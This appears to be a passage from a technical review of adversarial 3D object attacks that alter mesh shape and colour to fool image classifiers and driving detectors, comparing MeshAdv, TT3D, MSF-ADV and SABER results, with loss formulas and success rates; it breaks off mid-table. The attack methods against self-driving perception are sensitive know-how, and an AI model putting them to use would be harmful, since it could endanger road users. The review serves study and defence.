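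It is unclear whether neglecting the outline gradients helps or hurts the attack from new camera angles. Without them, Liu and colleagues had less control over the outline and might have missed useful deformations. But a change in the outline helps mainly from the direction for which the attacker made it, while a change in shading can remain visible from many sides. Settling this would require running the same attack with and without these gradients, which neither paper does.

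The attacker's goal is the only item in the table that can be ruled out as an explanation for the difference in results. MeshAdv's attacks were targeted, so if Liu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, they had the easier task and still did much worse.

The objects' colours may deserve more attention than the other differences. Liu and colleagues used realistic textures that still fit the correct label from every angle, whereas MeshAdv's plain objects lack this cue. Neither group tested the same objects with and without their texture.

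### What happens when colour may change too

Huang and colleagues tested each object in 100 random views. To compare with their own attack, TT3D, they built a version of MeshAdv that moves vertices and also changes colours without limit. When they tested each object on the same network they had used to make it, this version produced the chosen label in 99.9% of views for ResNet-101 and 99.1% for DenseNet-121. So one object can fool a network from many random angles if the attacker is free to repaint it.

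Moving the vertices contributed little to TT3D's success on those networks. With texture alone, the attack succeeded in 91.6% of views for ResNet-101 and 94.3% for DenseNet-121, compared with 89.0% and 96.7% when it changed both texture and shape.

Huang and colleagues also tried changing only the shape while keeping it natural. They say that this hardly ever produced an arbitrary target label, but give no figures. MeshAdv's rates of 28% to 79% come from narrower ranges of views and probably from a much shorter list of targets, so the two results don't conflict. Huang and colleagues' result does suggest that MeshAdv's rates would fall a lot further if the camera could go anywhere.

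### A cat from one side and a dog from the other

An attacker can also ask for a different wrong label in each view. The loss that Liu and colleagues use has one term that lowers the network's confidence in a label $L_d$ and another that raises its confidence in a label $L_i$:

$$C = -\text{CrossEntropy}(f(I), L_d) + \text{CrossEntropy}(f(I), L_i)$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$. They took a model of a jaguar and set $L_i$ to "cat" for one view and "dog" for another. After they added the gradients and moved the vertices, the classifier labelled the same shape a cat from the first angle and a dog from the second.

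Fooling the network with a different label from each of two views need not create much conflict between the two goals. The less the views overlap, the fewer faces appear in both, and the more freely the attacker can shape each side for its own camera. Limited overlap therefore helps here, although it makes unseen views harder to attack. Cameras on opposite sides of a simple convex object would see no faces in common, only the vertices along the border between the two halves.

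Liu and colleagues also made a mailbox that fools the classifier from several angles. Both objects are single examples, shown from the views that the attacker optimised. They did not measure how the classifier labels the jaguar from angles between those views. The jaguar's labels are also fairly close to the truth, since a jaguar is a large cat and has roughly the build of a dog. A jaguar classified as a teapot from one side and a bicycle from the other would be stronger evidence of how freely an attacker can choose the labels.

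### Recent work and moving cameras

Recent attacks designed to survive a change of viewpoint often use colour. *Tex3D* (2026) and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) both optimise the texture of a 3D object to attack networks that control robots. They use an object instead of a flat patch because a patch shrinks and distorts when the camera sees it at a steep angle. The attack is in the texture, and the object's shape only carries it.

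A defender can also use viewpoint by moving the camera. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a system that does this, REIN-EAD, in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. One part identifies the object from all the images so far, and another chooses where the camera goes next. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, rewarding each move according to how much the new image improved the prediction. In tests on 3D objects, the camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level with the object to directly overhead.

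One attack in these tests, called MeshAdv, succeeded in 96.19% of cases against an undefended classifier and in 4.34% against REIN-EAD. The original MeshAdv can change both shape and texture, but Yang and colleagues passed the gradients only to the texture, changing the colours in a patch that covered 20% of the object's bounding box from the front. The results are therefore not evidence that a moving observer defeats altered shapes.

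Even for patches, the success rate can exceed 4.34%. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded in 28.96% of cases. Moving the camera is also not enough by itself to stop attacks. In a separate test on face recognition, an attack built to withstand turns of up to 15 degrees still succeeded about 77% of the time when the camera moved at random.

A moving observer could plausibly do well against altered shapes, because a shape that fools a model only within a narrow range of angles will fail once the camera leaves that range. An attacker who knew about the defence would optimise over a wider range, where MeshAdv's success rates were lower. But REIN-EAD also relies on training on patched objects, and a deformed surface has no patch to recognise. One of REIN-EAD's reported failures involved a partly eaten apple with an adversarial patch. Yang and colleagues attribute the system's persistent uncertainty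 to the combination of the patch and the missing bite.

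## Tests on other renderers and other networks

An altered mesh might fool a network only because of a peculiarity of the renderer or the network. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of the renderer by rendering their shapes again in a program that calculates light more realistically. Liu and colleagues showed their images to networks whose gradients they had not used. Huang and colleagues changed both the renderer and the network, but they had altered their objects' colours as well as their shapes.

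### A renderer with shadows and bounced light

Xiao and colleagues took the shapes from their classifier tests and rendered them in Mitsuba, a physically based renderer. They kept the camera, lighting and network the same. Unlike the Neural Mesh Renderer, Mitsuba includes shadows and light that bounces between surfaces.

A rough calculation suggests that shadows and bounced light can easily change an image more than MeshAdv's attack did. Suppose a white face is lit by an ambient light of 0.2 and a lamp of 0.8 at 45 degrees. If a wing blocks the lamp, the face darkens by about 144 levels out of 255. In a chair whose square seat and square backrest meet at right angles, about a fifth of the light leaving the seat reaches the backrest. If both are grey and reflect half the light that falls on them, and the seat is well lit, the bounced light brightens the backrest by about 9 levels. MeshAdv's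 deformations probably changed the shading by only a level or two. Shadows and bounced light do less harm per level, though, because they aren't aimed at a network's weaknesses.

Xiao and colleagues had optimised each mesh towards one target label. In Mitsuba, they counted how often the network gave any wrong label at all:

| Target label of the mesh | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
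| bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

The networks rarely gave the label the attacker had chosen. Xiao and colleagues write that the targeted attack "barely transfers" in this setting.

Xiao and colleagues kept only images in which both networks recognised the unaltered object, but they checked this in the Neural Mesh Renderer. They don't report how often the networks recognised the unaltered objects in Mitsuba, so the new lighting alone may have caused some of these errors.

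The change of renderer can't have caused all of the errors, because the rates differ too much between targets. Each row starts from the same unaltered objects, minus the target class, so any two rows share five of their six starting classes. If the classes contribute equally, errors unrelated to the attack could make two rows differ by at most a sixth, or 17 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest rows is 33 points for DenseNet and 51 for Inception-v3. The lowest row also suggests that, unless the deformations often corrected a mistake, the change of renderer alone caused errors in no more than about a third of the images of objects other than chairs.

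It is unclear why shapes aimed at "chair" survive least often. Perhaps "chair" is an easy label to reach, so a small deformation is enough, and its effect is more easily lost. The size of the deformations for each target would help to settle this, but Xiao and colleagues don't list it.

The loss of the target label is easier to explain, because a targeted attack keeps working only if that label scores higher than the classifiers' other 999 labels. MeshAdv's binary search also looks for the mildest deformation that works in a single image, which leaves the target label only a small margin when the lighting changes.

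### Estimating an unknown camera and light

Xiao and colleagues then designed a harder test, in which the attacker knows neither the camera position nor the lighting of the final scene. The attacker does have the original mesh $S$, one Mitsuba image $I'$ that contains it, a mask $M$ marking the pixels the object covers, and the network. Xiao and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but only the renderer and its settings are hidden. The procedure has four steps:

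1. Estimate the camera by matching the object's outline. The attacker looks for the camera $\hat P$ that minimises $\|R_{\text{mask}}(S; P) - M\|^2$, where $R_{\text{mask}}$ draws only the silhouette. The lighting has no effect on a silhouette.
2. Estimate the lighting with that camera held fixed. The attacker looks for the lights $\hat L$ that minimise $\|M \circ (R(S; \hat P, L) - I')\|^2$. Multiplying by the mask removes every pixel outside the object.
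3. Run MeshAdv in the simple renderer with $\hat P$ and $\hat L$, adding small random changes to both during the optimisation, and continue until the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence.
4. Put the altered mesh into the original scene, render it in Mitsuba and run the network on the result.

In step 2, they fit five distant lamps and an ambient light. The fit can't be exact, because in Mitsuba the light that reaches the object varies from place to place, while the simple renderer applies the same lamps everywhere. The random changes in step 3, a small version of expectation over transformation, are meant to absorb the error.

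Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the procedure twice. They first replaced an aeroplane in an outdoor scene under a sky light with its altered mesh, which changed the classifier's label from "airliner" to the target "hammerhead". They then placed the Stanford Bunny in a scene with several chairs and deformed the bunny so that the detector YOLOv3 would miss the leftmost chair. YOLOv3 missed that chair in the Mitsuba image too. They also included control images with the unaltered bunny.

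So a targeted attack can survive a change of renderer, but the evidence is two scenes that the attackers picked, without a success rate. The first target is also fairly convenient, since a hammerhead shark has a long body and fins that stick out like wings.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure made the difference. In the earlier test, the attacker knew the exact camera and lamp settings and the targeted attack still mostly failed, so knowing the settings is not enough. Fitting the lights to a Mitsuba image may instead have helped by making the simple renderer's picture look more like Mitsuba's. The random changes and the requirement of high confidence could also explain the improvement. Repeating the attack with each of these left out in turn would show which ones matter.

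### The same images on other networks

Liu and colleagues took 5,000 adversarial examples that they had made for ResNet and ran four other networks on them. These are the success rates:

| Change | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 70.3% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 40.1% |
| Lighting | 81.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 43.5% |

The target label is optional in the loss function, so the success rates probably count any wrong label. Shape changes fool other networks almost as well as lighting changes do, although they did far worse when the camera moved. Switching networks doesn't change the image, so a dent visible from only one side can still fool the new network.

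These rates, too, may include mistakes that the networks were already making, because Liu and colleagues don't report how the four networks labelled the unaltered objects. This is a real concern because AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, have the highest rates. DenseNet is closest to ResNet in accuracy and in its use of connections that skip layers. If shared weaknesses were the main cause, one might expect the attack to transfer best to DenseNet, but its rate is the lowest. A fair estimate would start from images that the second network classifies correctly and subtract the effect of random displacements, which fooled ResNet-101 in 17.5% of cases.

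Even so, 40% on DenseNet is high if that network recognised most of the objects before they were altered. It is reasonable evidence that some altered shapes mislead several networks.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Huang and colleagues got a very different result with their strengthened version of MeshAdv, which also allows unlimited colour changes. They attacked 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories, each with a randomly chosen target label, and counted how often a network gave that label in 100 random views.

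The attack almost always worked on the surrogate network. On ten other networks, it succeeded in only 0.84% to 8.73% of views with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, and in 1.10% to 3.91% with DenseNet-121. The highest rate, 8.73%, was for ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-101.

The gap between 40–71% and 1–9% is mainly due to the attacks' different goals. Liu and colleagues probably accepted any wrong label, whereas Huang and colleagues required one particular label out of 1,000. Picking labels at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so even 0.84% is above chance. MeshAdv's results in Mitsuba follow the same pattern, with an error in about 60% of images but rarely the intended one. An untargeted success rate also includes any errors caused by an object's odd pose rather than by the attack, and these errors would hardly ever produce the attacker's chosen label.

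The number of views tested also affects the transfer rate. An attack by Liu and colleagues counted as a success if it fooled the second network in the same single image that had fooled the first. In the test by Huang and colleagues, an object that fools the second network from only one angle scores 1%. But viewpoint alone can't explain the failure on the second network, because the same objects fooled the first network from almost every angle.

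Huang and colleagues blame the poor transfer on overfitting. A mesh has thousands of vertices, and if the attacker can set each colour separately, the optimiser finds fine noise that fools one network but has little effect on another. This is plausible, but the comparison puts MeshAdv at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues removed the limit on colour partly to "further accentuate the limitations of this method". A penalty on noisy colours might have made the result better looking and more transferable. The figures of 1% to 9% therefore describe a modified attack and are weak evidence of how well MeshAdv's shapes would transfer with their plain colours.

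### Changing colours through a radiance field

Huang and colleagues instead propose TT3D, an attack that avoids setting colours one vertex at a time. It first fits a neural radiance field to pictures of an object from several sides. This field is a function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, meaning how solid the object is at that point. TT3D stores the field in two three-dimensional grids of numbers, one for geometry and one for colour, and uses a small neural network to read each grid.

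A standard algorithm called marching cubes then turns the density into a triangle mesh. The colour of a vertex at position $v$ is

$$c(v) = M\big(G(v;\, \Theta_G);\; \Theta_M\big)$$

where $G$ looks up the colour grid near $v$, $M$ is the small network that translates what it finds into a colour, and $\Theta_G$ and $\Theta_M$ are their adjustable numbers. The attacker leaves the colours themselves alone and changes these parameters, together with the vertex positions $V'$:

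$$\min_{V',\, \Theta_G,\, \Theta_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{views}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}\big] + \beta\, L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The average runs over random viewpoints, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalties on changes in appearance and shape.

Nearby vertices use the same part of the grid, and every vertex depends on the same small network, so the attacker can't easily give each one an unrelated colour. Mariani and colleagues restricted shapes in a similar way by allowing only smooth waves of displacement. With TT3D's restriction, the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-101, falls from 99.90% to 88.98%, but the rates on the ten other networks rise to between 51.54% and 89.14%.

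Averaged over those ten networks, the attack succeeds in 33% of views if it changes only the small network's parameters, 53% if it changes only the grid's, and 65% if it changes both.

TT3D moves the mesh vertices directly, as MeshAdv does. It could in principle change the shape through the geometry grid instead, but Huang and colleagues decided against this because small changes to the grid deform the object a lot. Keeping the shape close to the original would also require running marching cubes repeatedly during the optimisation, which takes too long.

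### What the moved vertices add

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with the vertices fixed, and also rendered the finished objects in two programs that the attack had not used, MeshLab and Blender. The table gives the success rates on each surrogate and the average over the ten other networks, calculated from their results for each network:

| Attack and renderer | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Ten others | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Ten others |
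|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened MeshAdv | 99.9% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 2.2% |
| TT3D, colour only | 91.6% | 61.1% | 94.3% | 44.7% |
| TT3D, colour and shape | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| The same objects in MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| The same objects in Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |

Moving the vertices raised the success rate on all ten other networks with both surrogates. The average gain was 4 percentage points with ResNet-101 as the surrogate and 6 with the other. The ResNet-101 average falls to 3 points without DenseNet-121, where the rate rose by 16.

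The gains all have the same sign, but they come from the same 100 objects, and views of one object tend to succeed or fail together. If five objects went from always failing to always succeeding, that would produce a gain of 5 points.

Huang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with their claim that changing the renderer causes no significant loss. In MeshLab, the success rate on ResNet-101 falls by 28 points. On the ten other networks, the average success rate falls by between 12 and 18 points in both programs. Still, after a change of both renderer and network, the attack produces the chosen label in 35% to 49% of views, so it keeps far more of its effect than MeshAdv's targeted shapes did in Mitsuba.

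One likely reason is that differences in colour survive a change of lighting better than differences in shape do. A renderer multiplies the colour of a face by the light that falls on it, so a patch of paint twice as bright as its neighbour stays roughly twice as bright under any lamp. Away from the outline, a dent is visible only through shading, which changes between renderers. TT3D also optimises over many random views, so its objects have to be less dependent on details from the start. The two explanations can't be separated without a shape-only version optimised in the same way.

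### The price of looking natural

With a penalty weight of $\beta = 100$, the target label appears in more than 80% of views on most of the networks. At the default of 1,000, the rate ranges from 52% to 89% depending on the network, and at 10,000 it is above 30% on all of them.

Huang and colleagues measure the visible change with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and gives lower values to more similar pairs. The reconstructed object scores 0.029 before the attack. TT3D's objects score 0.087 at the highest weight, 0.115 at the default and 0.145 at the lowest, while the strengthened MeshAdv scores 0.191. TT3D therefore causes less visible change than this baseline, and it also transfers better. LPIPS doesn't separate changes of colour from changes of shape, so these scores don't show how much of the visible change comes from the geometry.

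Some of the objects also misled models that do more than classify. Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, reported the target label in 76.94% of tests. BLIP, which writes captions, included the target label in 97 of 300 captions (32.33%). Every picture showed the object alone on a white background. Huang and colleagues report no results for unaltered objects. This omission matters most for Grounding DINO, because a detector prompted to find a stove may sometimes report a loaf of bread as one without any attack, if the bread is the only object in the picture. BLIP's captions named the target label without such a hint, so its result is more convincing, even though the rate is lower.

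Natural-looking changes to shape alone almost never produced an arbitrary target label, even on the surrogate. TT3D's penalties may restrict such attacks unusually strongly, because the penalty on differences between images grows whenever the shading changes, and a shape attack alters the image mainly through shading.

### Networks of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of rendered, shape-only attacks on an image classifier, object detector or multimodal model released in 2025 or 2026. Hull and colleagues noted in their survey that attacks through differentiable renderers mostly target ordinary classifiers and detectors, and listed newer architectures such as ViT as future work.

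TT3D's ten test networks include two transformers, the design behind most current vision models. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded in 69.80% of views on Swin-B and 55.84% on ViT-B/16, compared with 51.54% on the much older VGG-19. The transformers were not clearly better protected against altered colours. It is unknown whether this also holds for altered shapes, and both transformers are small and old by the standards of 2026.

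Recent attacks on 3D objects tend not to change the shape of a rendered mesh. *Tex3D*, for example, changes only the texture. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns PointLLM and GPT4Point, multimodal models that answer questions about 3D objects. Both take point clouds as input, so shading does not affect them. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate adversarial objects from a text description and aim for transfer to unknown networks. These objects have no original mesh from which to measure displacement.

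Two other projects do deform meshes. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small shape changes that make a robot fail at handling an object in simulation, so it tests manipulation rather than image recognition. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) places an adversarial object next to a car so that a camera-based detector misses the car or locates it wrongly, but it optimises the object's shape and appearance together.

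The closest recent experiment is in *AdvMTO*, where Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the traffic cone attack from *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They kept the cone's texture fixed and optimised one mesh for each of three driving detectors. They counted the attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the cone fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. Among the detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, the attack succeeded in 72.54% of placements against DeepInteraction and 3.01% against BEVFusion. It succeeded in 41.90% against BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

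BEVFormer is therefore the relevant case for attacks on images, and 41.90% is a substantial success rate for a single shape across many scenes. Changing only the colours of a comparable cone succeeded 85.47% of the time. On the other two detectors, some of the effect of shape comes through the LiDAR data. When Cui and colleagues gave BEVFusion the LiDAR data of one of their own altered cones with unaltered camera images, its average confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.24. With altered images and unaltered LiDAR data, it fell only to 0.37, even though the images showed changes in both colour and shape.

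The experiment is new, but the detectors date from 2022 and 2023. Cui and colleagues also tested each mesh only on the detector it was made for, so the spread from 3% to 73% reflects how easily each detector can be attacked directly, not how well attacks transfer between detectors.

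## Tests with altered shapes inserted into driving recordings

Researchers render an altered mesh into frames recorded by a real car, then run driving software on the result. This lets them test the shape among other cars, signs and uneven light that the attacker didn't choose, without building anything. The software has to detect objects, and most of the attacked systems also use LiDAR, so it takes some work to isolate the effect of shape on the camera model.

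### How an object gets into a recording

Driving recordings come with calibration data that relate positions around the car to pixels in each camera. The program places the mesh at a chosen spot, such as on the road 7 metres ahead, and a differentiable renderer draws it over the recorded frame. For LiDAR, the program simulates laser beams at the same angles as the real sensor's, finds where each beam first hits the mesh, and adds those points to the recorded point cloud. The same mesh therefore appears in both the image and the point cloud, so a dent that changes the image can also move the LiDAR points.

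The program also has to work out which objects block others from view. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) estimate the distance of every pixel in the recorded frame and discard any part of the mesh that is farther away than the scene at the same pixel.

Inserting any object can cause detection errors, because the object may cover part of a car or be unlike the objects in the detector's training data. A fair test therefore compares the detector's results with the altered object to its results with the same object before the attack.

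### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Four of the five people who made MeshAdv also worked on MSF-ADV, the attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. MSF-ADV changes only the shape of an object in the road. The researchers could have changed the object's colours too, but decided that this would make it more conspicuous and harder to print.

In simplified notation, MSF-ADV minimises

$$C(V') = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[c_{\text{cam}}(t(V')) + c_{\text{LiDAR}}(t(V'))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{shape}}(V')$$

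where $c_{\text{cam}}$ and $c_{\text{LiDAR}}$ are the two networks' confidences that an object is present, and $t$ is a random shift or rotation. The camera gradient comes from the Neural Mesh Renderer. The shape penalty and the 2-centimetre displacement bound are the ones described earlier.

The LiDAR gradient has a problem much like the jumps at the edges of a triangle. Many LiDAR networks divide space into cells and use summaries such as the number of points in each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing. MSF-ADV replaces this yes-or-no value with a steep but smooth one. Along one axis, a point at $u$ counts towards a cell with centre $u_m$ and length $L$ by

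$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \tanh\big(\mu\,(|u - u_m| - \tfrac{L}{2})\big)\Big]$$

and the program multiplies the values for the three axes. With $L = 1$ and the default $\mu = 100$, the value is almost exactly 1 at a distance of 0.45 from the centre, 0.5 on the boundary and 0.02 at a distance of 0.52. In tests on 20 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 75% with $\mu = 10$ and to 60% with $\mu = 1000$. A gentle slope misjudges which cell a point is in, while a very steep one brings back the missing gradient.

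The main test used 100 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from a car. Each scene is a single frame. The target models came from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and from Autoware.AI, another open-source system, whose camera model is YOLOv3. The objects were a traffic cone 1 metre high, a bench, and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. An attack counted as successful only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object:

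| LiDAR model | Camera model | Cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100% | 97% |

The researchers tested each object only with models that support its type. They used this strict criterion because both systems combine the two models' detections by fixed rules, none of which can recover an object that neither model detects.

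Every success requires the camera model to miss the object, so that model must have missed the altered objects at least 91% to 100% of the time. But the alterations may not have caused all of these misses. The researchers chose scenes in which the system detected the unaltered object, but in their defence tests they count an object as detected if either model finds it. If they chose the scenes by the same rule, the camera model may already have missed some of the unaltered objects.

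The attacker also optimises a shape for each scene and then tests it in that scene. This resembles MeshAdv's test, which used a separate mesh for each image, although here the background is real.

### Random noise, random search and tighter bounds

To check that the attack does more than damage the cone, the researchers added random noise to its vertices. Both models missed the noisy cone in only 8% of scenes. The noise moved each vertex 3.35 centimetres on average. The reported average for the attack is 3.28 centimetres, although its 5.92 centimetres summed over the three axes would imply at least 3.42. The displacements were about equal in size, so their direction matters. But this control, too, counts only scenes in which both models failed, so the 8% would leave out any in which the noise fooled the camera model but not the LiDAR model.

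A second comparison replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random shapes and recombines them. It tried 2,000 shapes per scene, twice as many as MSF-ADV, and succeeded in 9% of scenes. The resulting shapes had moved less than MSF-ADV's, by 2.85 centimetres summed over the axes, so one might suspect that the deformation was just too small. The tests with tighter bounds rule this out:

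| Bound per axis | Average movement, summed over axes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 5.92 cm | 100% |
| 1 cm | 2.84 cm | 93% |
| 0.5 cm | 1.38 cm | 76% |

With a 1-centimetre bound, the gradient attack moved the vertices as far as the genetic algorithm did and succeeded ten times as often.

These displacements are small in the image. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of roughly 720 pixels, so a cone 1 metre high and 7 metres away is about 100 pixels tall, and a displacement of 2 centimetres covers about 2 pixels. A displacement of half a centimetre covers about half a pixel, and the attack still succeeds in three-quarters of the scenes.

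### Approaching the cone

Missing a cone in one frame doesn't cause an accident if the car detects it in the next. The researchers therefore rendered the cone at 20 random positions in each of three distance ranges between 5 and 35 metres, chosen to match braking distances at about 20 to 55 miles per hour. The attack succeeded at about 80% of positions. Adding expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over random positions and small rotations, raised this to about 96%, with hardly any difference between the ranges.

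The cone never stood more than 10 centimetres from the centre of the lane, so the horizontal viewing angle changed by about 1 degree at most. The camera looks down more steeply on a nearby cone, which changes the vertical angle by perhaps 10 degrees. This range is realistic for a car approaching in its lane, but narrow compared with the 15 to 60 degrees in MeshAdv's tests. The detection rate for the unaltered cone at these positions is also missing. At 35 metres the cone would be about 20 pixels tall, so the models might sometimes miss it without any attack.

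The toy car shapes also transferred between the four combinations of models, with an average success rate of about 75%. In eight of the twelve possible transfers, only one of the two networks changes, so the shapes were already optimised against the other.

### Collisions, observers and defences

A detector's mistakes can't change the car's path in a recording, so the researchers also put one of their cones in LGSVL, a driving simulator. A simulated car controlled by Apollo drove along a single-lane road at 30 kilometres per hour. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, and in another 100 runs with the unaltered cone it stopped in front of it every time. According to the logs, both sensors' models missed the altered cone in every frame.

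The runs differed only through random variation in the simulation and in message timing, so they are closer to one test repeated 100 times than to 100 separate tests. They also include a change of renderer, because the simulator draws its scenes with a game engine. This cone did well compared with MeshAdv's shapes, which usually lost their chosen label in Mitsuba. However, it had the easier goal of going undetected, and the optimisation had covered many positions.

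In a user study, 105 people with driving experience looked at cones rendered into KITTI frames. About 60% considered the altered cone a valid traffic cone, about the same share as for the unaltered one. Fewer considered the two cones with ordinary damage valid. Participants chose the altered cone least often when asked which cone had the most anomalous shape.

This is a better test of concealment than MeshAdv's study, because participants had to judge the shape itself. Still, about 40% rejected the unaltered cone, probably because its rendered colour and shading didn't match the photograph. A poor rendering could make small differences in shape harder to notice. The study also tested only one altered cone, in two street scenes.

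Simple defences only partly reduced the attacks' success. Of four ways to simplify the sensor data, median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, worked best. It reduced the success rate for the altered cone from 100% to 66% without harming detection of the unaltered cone. Retraining YOLOv3 on altered benches reduced the benches' success rate to 69%. A less computationally demanding form of adversarial training, which generates new attacks during training, reduced it only to 95%. The attacker did not know about these defences, and one who optimised against them could probably succeed more often.

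### Objects on car roofs

MSF-ADV hides the object it alters. Other attacks hide a car by putting an altered object near it, as MeshAdv did with the rabbit and the table. These attacks are also designed to make one object work in every scene.

Tu and colleagues, who had already hidden cars from LiDAR with a roof object, extended the idea to cameras. They start with a sphere of 162 vertices and 320 faces, and optimise its shape and colours over thousands of cars. The attack is therefore tested on cars that were not used to make it. The target is MMF, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data inside one network. These are the shares of detected cars that the object hid, on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities:

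| Object | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colours | 5.68% | 5.06% |
| Optimised against LiDAR data | 7.99% | 9.52% |
| Optimised against images | 26.06% | 42.81% |
| Optimised against both | 32.76% | 43.15% |

A car counts as hidden if no predicted box overlaps its true box by more than 70% of their combined area, so cars that the detector found but located badly also count as hidden.

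The attack on images is clearly the effective one, but it changes shape and colour together. The attack on LiDAR data in effect changes only shape, because the simulated laser points don't depend on colour. It hides only 2 to 4 percentage points more cars than a random object, but its gradient never passes through the image. Tu and colleagues therefore don't measure how effective a shape would be if the attacker optimised it against the camera alone. The mesh also gives the attacker far more control over colour than shape, with 24,000 colour values but only 486 vertex coordinates, because each face has a grid of 5 by 5 colours.

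Adversarial training worked much better here than against MSF-ADV. It reduced the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43.15% to 7.83%, and to 3.57% with extra layers that filter noise from the network's image features. JPEG compression had no effect. The undefended detector was vulnerable mainly through its images, so these results are probably more informative about colours than shapes.

*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating the effects of shape and colour. This attack also puts one object on every car, starting from a sphere with 162 vertices, but gives each vertex a single colour, so the attacker controls 486 colour values and 486 coordinates. One of the targets, EPNet, combines images and LiDAR data inside the network, as MMF does. In 3,769 KITTI frames not used for training, a plain grey sphere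 hid 5.45% of the cars that EPNet had detected. An optimised shape in the same grey hid 5.91%, and optimised colours on the sphere hid 48.64%.

Altering colour is far more effective than altering shape, although both give the attacker the same number of values to adjust. Optimising the shape without colour adds less than half a percentage point to the effect of the sphere. This is good evidence that shape alone was a weak attack on this detector, but it doesn't show how well shape can fool a camera. Abdelfattah and colleagues call the grey version a LiDAR-only attack and don't specify whether its gradient also passes through the image. The mesh also has only 320 faces, which gives the attacker little control over fine shading.

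Changing both shape and colour hid 63.19% of cars, nearly 15 percentage points more than changing colour alone. The new shape may have confused the LiDAR part of the network. A simpler possible explanation is that it gave the attacker a larger surface to paint, since the sphere was 80 centimetres wide and the optimised shape could grow to 120 centimetres.

### Why the plain sphere matters

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) had earlier attacked a different kind of system, Frustum-PointNet, in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*. In this system, YOLOv3 finds cars in the image, and a second network then examines only the LiDAR points in those regions. They optimised the shape against the LiDAR network and the colours against YOLOv3, so we can't tell from the experiment how the shape affects the camera model.

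The measure was average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. For partly hidden cars, the object reduced it from 83.62% to 22.67%, the relative drop of nearly 73% that the paper reports. For clearly visible cars, the shape alone reduced it from 85.66% to 37.36%.

That experiment had no plain object for comparison, so it does not show how much of the large effect on LiDAR came from the optimised shape. The group's later paper adds a grey sphere as a comparison. The score for clearly visible cars was 91.17% with no object, 52.81% with the sphere on the roof and 37.36% with the optimised shape, so the sphere alone produced about 70% of the drop. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that this happened because the LiDAR network's training data rarely included objects on cars.

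*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports the same problem with detectors that use only LiDAR. An earlier optimised mesh did worse than a plain sphere against one of them.

### One object beside the car

In *SABER*, Li and colleagues attack detectors that work without LiDAR, combining images from six cameras around a car into a top-down map of the surroundings. They place the adversarial object next to other people's cars, because an attacker may not be able to touch the cars themselves. The object starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres high and 60 centimetres wide. They optimise a single mesh on 28,130 moments from nuScenes, another public collection of driving recordings, and test it on 6,019 others.

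The loss has three parts. One lowers the detector's confidence in nearby vehicles, one pushes their predicted boxes away from the true positions, and one makes the top-down map differ from the map without the object. No vertex may move more than 10 centimetres, but the loss does not penalize rough surfaces.

With no object inserted, the detector BEVDet had a mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.309. The unoptimised cylinders lowered it to 0.263, and the optimised ones to 0.130. More than a quarter of the drop with optimised cylinders therefore came from the presence of cylinders rather than from the optimisation.

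In that version of the test, the renderer drew the objects in front of everything, even vehicles that should have hidden them. With correct occlusion, the score was 0.275 with the unoptimised cylinders and 0.160 with the optimised ones. The attack still worked, but its effect was smaller than in the first set of figures.

Li and colleagues also optimised shape and colour separately, again without correct occlusion. Here are the results next to those for EPNet:

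| Object | EPNet: cars hidden | BEVDet: mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
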